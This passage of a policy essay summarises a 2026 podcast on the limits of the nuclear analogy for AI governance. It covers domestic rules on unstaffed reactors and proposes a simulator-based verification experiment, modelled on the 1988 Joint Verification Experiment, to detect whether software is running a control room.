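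In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that domestic rules for AI are more urgent than international ones. The United States is considering reactors with no operators on site. If it decided that its own plants could run without them, it could hardly ask China to keep five people in a control room.

Panda also urges experts to do the technical work now, even while an agreement looks unlikely. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, and two years later both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests. A similar experiment for staffing could use a training simulator in each country. Each side would try to run its simulator with software while visitors from the other side tried to detect this, and neither would have to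 show the other a working reactor.
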